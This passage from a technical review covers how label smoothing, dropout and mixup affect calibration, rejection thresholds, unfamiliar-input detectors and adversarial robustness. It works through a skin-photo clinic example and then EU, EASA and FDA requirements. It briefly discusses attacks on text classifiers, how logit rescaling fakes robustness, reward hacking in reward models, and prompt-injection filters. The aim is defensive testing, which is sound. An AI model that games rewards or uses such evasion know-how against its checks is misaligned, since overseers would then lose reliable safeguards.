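The gains were generally smaller when the test data came from a different dataset. For BERT trained on film reviews and tested on restaurant reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 98.3% and BAE's from 63.7% to 60.7%, but SemAttack's fell more, from 95.8% to 68.2%.

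Smoothing also reduced average confidence in the wrong answer, from 87% to 68%, when BAE attacks caused BERT to misclassify film reviews. But with two classes and ε = 0.45, the training target for the correct class is 0.775, so confidence should fall on right answers too. The figures therefore don't show that smoothing makes attacked inputs easier to distinguish from ordinary ones.

The evaluation does not rule out gradient masking, and some results suggest it. Smoothing helped most against SemAttack, which relies on gradients. On restaurant reviews, SemAttack fooled the smoothed BERT 36% of the time, while TextFooler, which has no access to gradients, fooled it 93% of the time. This comparison is only suggestive because the attacks allow different changes, but TextFooler's success rate shows that the smoothed model was still easy to fool.

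Attacks that don't use gradients can fail for a similar reason, because they rely on how each replacement changes the model's confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with DeBERTa, another text classifier, on film reviews. They rescaled its logits until its confidence was almost always near 100%. Every prediction stayed the same, yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18% to 54%. When the attacker undid the rescaling before searching for replacements, accuracy fell back to 18%.

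Smoothing pushes models toward underconfidence, and extreme underconfidence had a weaker effect. It raised accuracy from 18% to 21% under TextFooler and from 20% to 32% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but not under BAE. Raina and colleagues removed most of these gains by choosing the temperature that made the attack most successful. They did not test label smoothing, and their model was far more underconfident than a smoothed one, with a confidence of almost exactly 50% on two classes. Yang and colleagues report no attacks on a rescaled model. Smoothing's gains against BAE may be partly real, since underconfidence alone did not improve accuracy under that attack, but measuring how much of the benefit remains would require a test with rescaled logits.

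### Dropout in pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT, GPT-2 and other early language models used a dropout rate of 0.1 in pretraining. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) says that large models now usually leave it out, and gives LLaMA, from 2023, as an example of an open model with no reported dropout. The reason is that a large model is typically trained on each piece of text only once, so it has little chance to memorise its training data.

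Researchers pretrained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. Models without dropout predicted held-out text better than models with dropout. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at recognising grammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions after fine-tuning. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was worse than not using it.

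Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts stored in BERT. One editing method succeeded more often on the models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. They base their advice against dropout on capability and ease of editing, and did not measure calibration or resistance to attack.

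The advice also depends on the model seeing the data only once. High-quality text is running short, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes repeated passes over the same data as common. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that dropout is known to help when pretraining data repeats, so developers who reuse their data have a reason to test it again.

Dropout remains common in fine-tuning, where several passes over the data are normal. Liu and colleagues used it when fine-tuning BERT, even for models pretrained without it, and both instruction-tuning studies used a rate of 0.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a rate of 0.05 for some models in LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. If dropout acts only on those matrices, Monte Carlo dropout varies only their contribution, so the spread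 of the answers would reflect little of the uncertainty in the pretrained weights.

### Safety filters and reward models

No 2026 study appears to have isolated the effect of label smoothing, dropout or mixup on the reliability of safety filters or reward models. A safety filter is a classifier that flags harmful requests or responses, and a reward model scores a language model's answers during training.

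The closest evidence on label smoothing comes from *GRAM* (2025), a reward model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Ordinary smoothing raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. A version adapted to preference data reached 70.6% and 83.6%. These small gains in accuracy don't show whether the model's confidence in its choices became more reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes grading criteria from the reward. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without giving better answers, but it doesn't show how dropping units inside a network would affect a language model.

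*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a filter that screens for harmful content and prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a language model's input). The filter applies dropout at a rate of 0.10 before its output layers.

Calibration is a problem for such filters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate filters it tested, had a much higher ECE than the best-calibrated one and made more errors with confidence above 90%. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) studied systems that pass doubtful prompts to a stronger reviewer. These systems could keep missed injections to 1% only by passing on a very large share of prompts. Label smoothing might improve calibration but make it harder to pick out the prompts that need review. It had similar effects in image classifiers, but nobody seems to have tested for them in a safety filter.

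## Choosing and checking a training recipe for a safety-relevant system

A training recipe can suit one use of a classifier and harm another, so a team should first establish how the classifier's output will be used.

| Use of the output | Test that matters | Training choices that call for a fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| A probability that feeds a decision | Predicted against actual rates near the point where the decision changes | Label smoothing or mixup, especially in an ensemble or with MC dropout |
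| A threshold for handing over to a person | Error rate and coverage at the strictest limit the system must meet | Label smoothing above all, and mixup at strict limits |
| An alarm for unfamiliar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do | Label smoothing, mixup or CutMix, if the detector uses logits |
| A classifier that attackers can reach | Accuracy under AutoAttack and under attacks built for that model | Any of the three tricks used in place of adversarial training, and heavy smoothing with one-step adversarial training |

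ECE is often too coarse for making decisions. Suppose a screening programme recalls a patient whenever the predicted probability of disease exceeds 10%, because it considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its network has two classes and fits labels smoothed at ε = 0.1 perfectly, so it outputs $0.9q + 0.05$ for a patient whose true probability is $q$. This output reaches 10% when $q$ is 5.6%, so the programme recalls patients as if a missed case were 17 times as bad as a false alarm. At ε = 0.2 the output is $0.8q + 0.1$, and the programme recalls every patient with any chance of disease.

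The programme has to compare predicted and actual rates among patients near the 10% mark, because an average error of four or five points might look tolerable in a calibration report. Solving the formula for $q$ would undo the shift in this example, but it can't replace this check because real networks fit their labels only roughly.

If a system combines several uses, they have to be tested together. An attacker who knows that low-confidence answers go to a person will look for wrong answers with high confidence, so the test should count the wrong answers that the system accepts. An attacker could also try to overwhelm the reviewers by pushing many correct answers below the confidence threshold.

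### Replacing a backbone

A backbone is a pretrained network that a team adapts to its own task, usually by adding a new last layer and training further (fine-tuning). The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

A clinic uses a neural network to sort skin photographs into eight conditions. The system answers by itself when its confidence is at least 0.90 and sends the other photographs to a dermatologist. A separate detector flags a photograph as unfamiliar if the network's largest logit is below 9. The backbone's supplier then releases a more accurate version, with a fine-tuning script that now uses label smoothing and mixup. The team runs the script, sees accuracy on 10,000 held-out photographs rise from 90% to 92%, and deploys the new network without changing either threshold.

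| | Old network | New, old threshold | New, threshold lowered | New, normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photographs | 90% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Confidence threshold | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | refitted score |
| Photographs accepted | 7,000 | 2,500 | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| Errors among them | 70 | 50 | 175 | 72 |
| Error rate when accepted | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The clinic notices the first failure quickly, because the dermatologist now gets 7,500 photographs instead of 3,000. If the clinic lowers the threshold to bring the workload back to normal, the system accepts 175 errors instead of 70, and nothing in the daily routine reveals the increase. A stricter threshold doesn't help much either, because even the most confident quarter of the answers has an error rate of 2%.

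Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this problem, and measuring calibration might not have either. Even a perfectly calibrated network exceeds a 1% error limit if its most confident answers are right only 98% of the time. Measuring the error rate among accepted photographs, at the coverage the clinic needs, does reveal the problem. Coverage alone is easier to monitor because it needs no labels, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to stop and investigate, but it doesn't show whether the accepted answers have become safer.

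The detector fails in a similar way. With the old network, a threshold of 9 passed 95% of familiar photographs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The new network's logits are lower overall, so the same threshold passes only 40% of familiar photographs. If the team refits the threshold to pass 95% again, 75% of unfamiliar photographs pass too. A nearest-neighbour detector on the new network might let through 32%. The team has to measure how many unfamiliar photographs pass after refitting, using the detector it intends to use.

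Swapping in the other direction can be more dangerous. Suppose the old network was the smoothed one, with a threshold of 0.62, and the new one is plainly trained and overconfident. At the same threshold, the new network might accept 9,500 photographs with 500 errors. The dermatologist's workload falls and accuracy is the same or better, so the change may look like an improvement, even though the error rate among accepted photographs has doubled to 5.3%.

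### A checking procedure and its cost

1. **Find out and record the recipe.** The record should identify the exact file of weights, because one architecture name can cover several recipes, as with torchvision's two versions of ResNet-50. It should also list the loss, ε, α, dropout rates, augmentation, weight decay and length of training. This takes a few hours if the supplier has published its training script. If not, the outputs give rough clues. After smoothing at ε = 0.1 with 1,000 classes, confidence on easy training images tends to gather near 0.90, whereas plain training pushes much of it above 0.99.

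2. **Train a plain control.** The cleanest control is the same network with the same data and schedule but one-hot labels and unblended images. For a fine-tuned backbone this costs one more fine-tuning run, often a matter of hours. It leaves any effect of the supplier's own pretraining in place. Pretraining a second backbone from scratch would isolate that effect, but few teams can afford it. An older set of weights for the same architecture is a cheaper substitute, though it usually differs in more than one way.

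3. **Recalibrate and refit every threshold.** The computation takes minutes, and the main cost is labels. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 accepted images without a single error, or about 775 if three of them are wrong. At 70% coverage, 299 accepted images means labelling about 430. The team should fit the threshold on one set of images and check it on another, because a threshold chosen to look good on a set of images will look too good there.

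4. **Test the detector and the network as a pair.** The team has to collect unfamiliar inputs of the kinds it expects in use, and keep some kinds out of the detector's tuning. Collecting them is probably the most laborious part of the procedure. Detectors also have running costs. For a ResNet-50, a nearest-neighbour detector that stores the features of all 1.3 million ImageNet training images at ordinary precision needs about 10.6 GB.

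5. **Repeat over several seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Each repeat costs a full run. Suppose coverage at the required error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a measured advantage of 2 points means little. Ten runs each would reduce the standard error to 1.3. Repeated fine-tuning of one downloaded backbone understates the variation, since the pretraining never changes.

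6. **Attack the system adaptively.** This step matters only where someone has a motive and a way to alter the inputs. AutoAttack is a starting point, and the tester should add attacks that rescale the logits and average over any random masks. An attack with 100 steps, 10 random starts and 100 dropout masks needs 100,000 gradients per image, against one for FGSM. For 1,000 images, at 2,000 gradients a second, that takes about 14 hours. Designing the attack takes skilled labour as well, which may cost more than the computing.

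A team that can take only one of these steps should usually choose the third. It needs no retraining, and in the clinic's case it would have exposed the failure before any patient was affected.

### The case for keeping the tricks

Some systems use every answer, with no rejection threshold or alarm. For these, accuracy may matter more than anything else in the table of uses, and label smoothing and mixup often raise it. In the clinic's example, the new network makes 200 fewer errors per 10,000 photographs when it rejects none.

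Even where ranking matters, repairs after training take little work. Normalising the logits lets the clinic's new network classify 200 more photographs than the old one at the same error rate, without retraining. Retraining only the last layer, as AugDelete does, can restore much of a logit-based detector's performance with little loss of accuracy. Plain training also has drawbacks, since it leaves the network overconfident unless someone recalibrates it and lacks mixup's benefit on corrupted images.

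The objection is that the team must maintain every repair and refit it for each new backbone. None of these repairs gives a network real resistance to adversarial attacks.

Comparing the repaired network with the plain control largely settles whether the tricks are worth using. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes the new backbone with one-hot labels and gets 91.5% accuracy, with 74% coverage at a 1% error rate. The repaired network reaches only 72% coverage, so the clinic has little reason to use the tricks. If the control reaches only 68%, the tricks and the repair are worth keeping. The comparison is fair only if the clinic also tries recalibration and a better confidence score on the control.

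### What assurance rules ask about training

Rules for high-risk systems differ in whether a developer has to document the recipe or only show performance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with pretrained components. The article does not mention the training recipe, calibration or rejection, and it sets no numerical level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The clinic could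 truthfully declare its 92% accuracy without revealing that its rejection threshold had failed, although the broader duty of robustness might still require it to fix the problem.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. According to the European Commission's text, providers must describe the methods and steps of development, including any pretrained systems from third parties and how they used or modified them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces fuller wording, which adds key design choices and their rationale, what the system is designed to optimise for, and decisions about trade-offs. A decision to use mixup that improves accuracy but worsens detection arguably belongs in this documentation. But these requirements don't name any training technique, so a provider could omit ε or α and believe the description is complete.

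The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety law. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, only limited parts of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead.

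In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to record their choice of loss function and its link to the performance metrics, the hyperparameters, the weight initialisation method, and acceptable levels of robustness and stability. Applicants should also analyse how stable training is. EASA names random initialisation as one source of instability, which is a reason to test several seeds. Robustness tests should include unfamiliar inputs and adversarial cases. EASA also warns that changing the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

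Its treatment of downloaded models leaves a gap for backbones. If an applicant uses an off-the-shelf model as it is, the objective that covers the loss function and hyperparameters does not apply, though the applicant must still assess the reuse and test performance. If the applicant fine-tunes the model, that objective applies again. The applicant must then record the fine-tuning recipe, but may know the pretraining recipe only from the supplier's documents.

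These are guidelines, and they are changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the AI Act. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

**US medical devices.** The US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes the most specific requests about the recipe. It asks manufacturers to describe their regularisation techniques (which would cover label smoothing, dropout and mixup), data augmentation, loss function and other hyperparameters. If they used a pretrained model, they should name its training data and explain how they obtained the model. They should also explain how they set any thresholds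 and whether they calibrated the output. The description should be detailed enough "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model".

Performance needs separate evidence, from data independent of development and generally from different clinical sites. The draft calls for confidence intervals, results for subgroups of patients, and performance at each operating point (a threshold setting at which the device can run). Measuring performance at each operating point comes closest to the test the clinic skipped. The draft also calls for an assessment of any differences between the version the manufacturer tested and the one it released.

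The document is a draft, and its recommendations are non-binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA has already finalised a related guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device, and the tests those changes must pass, before making them. A manufacturer that expects to replace its backbone could use one to commit in advance to refitting the rejection threshold and retesting the detector.
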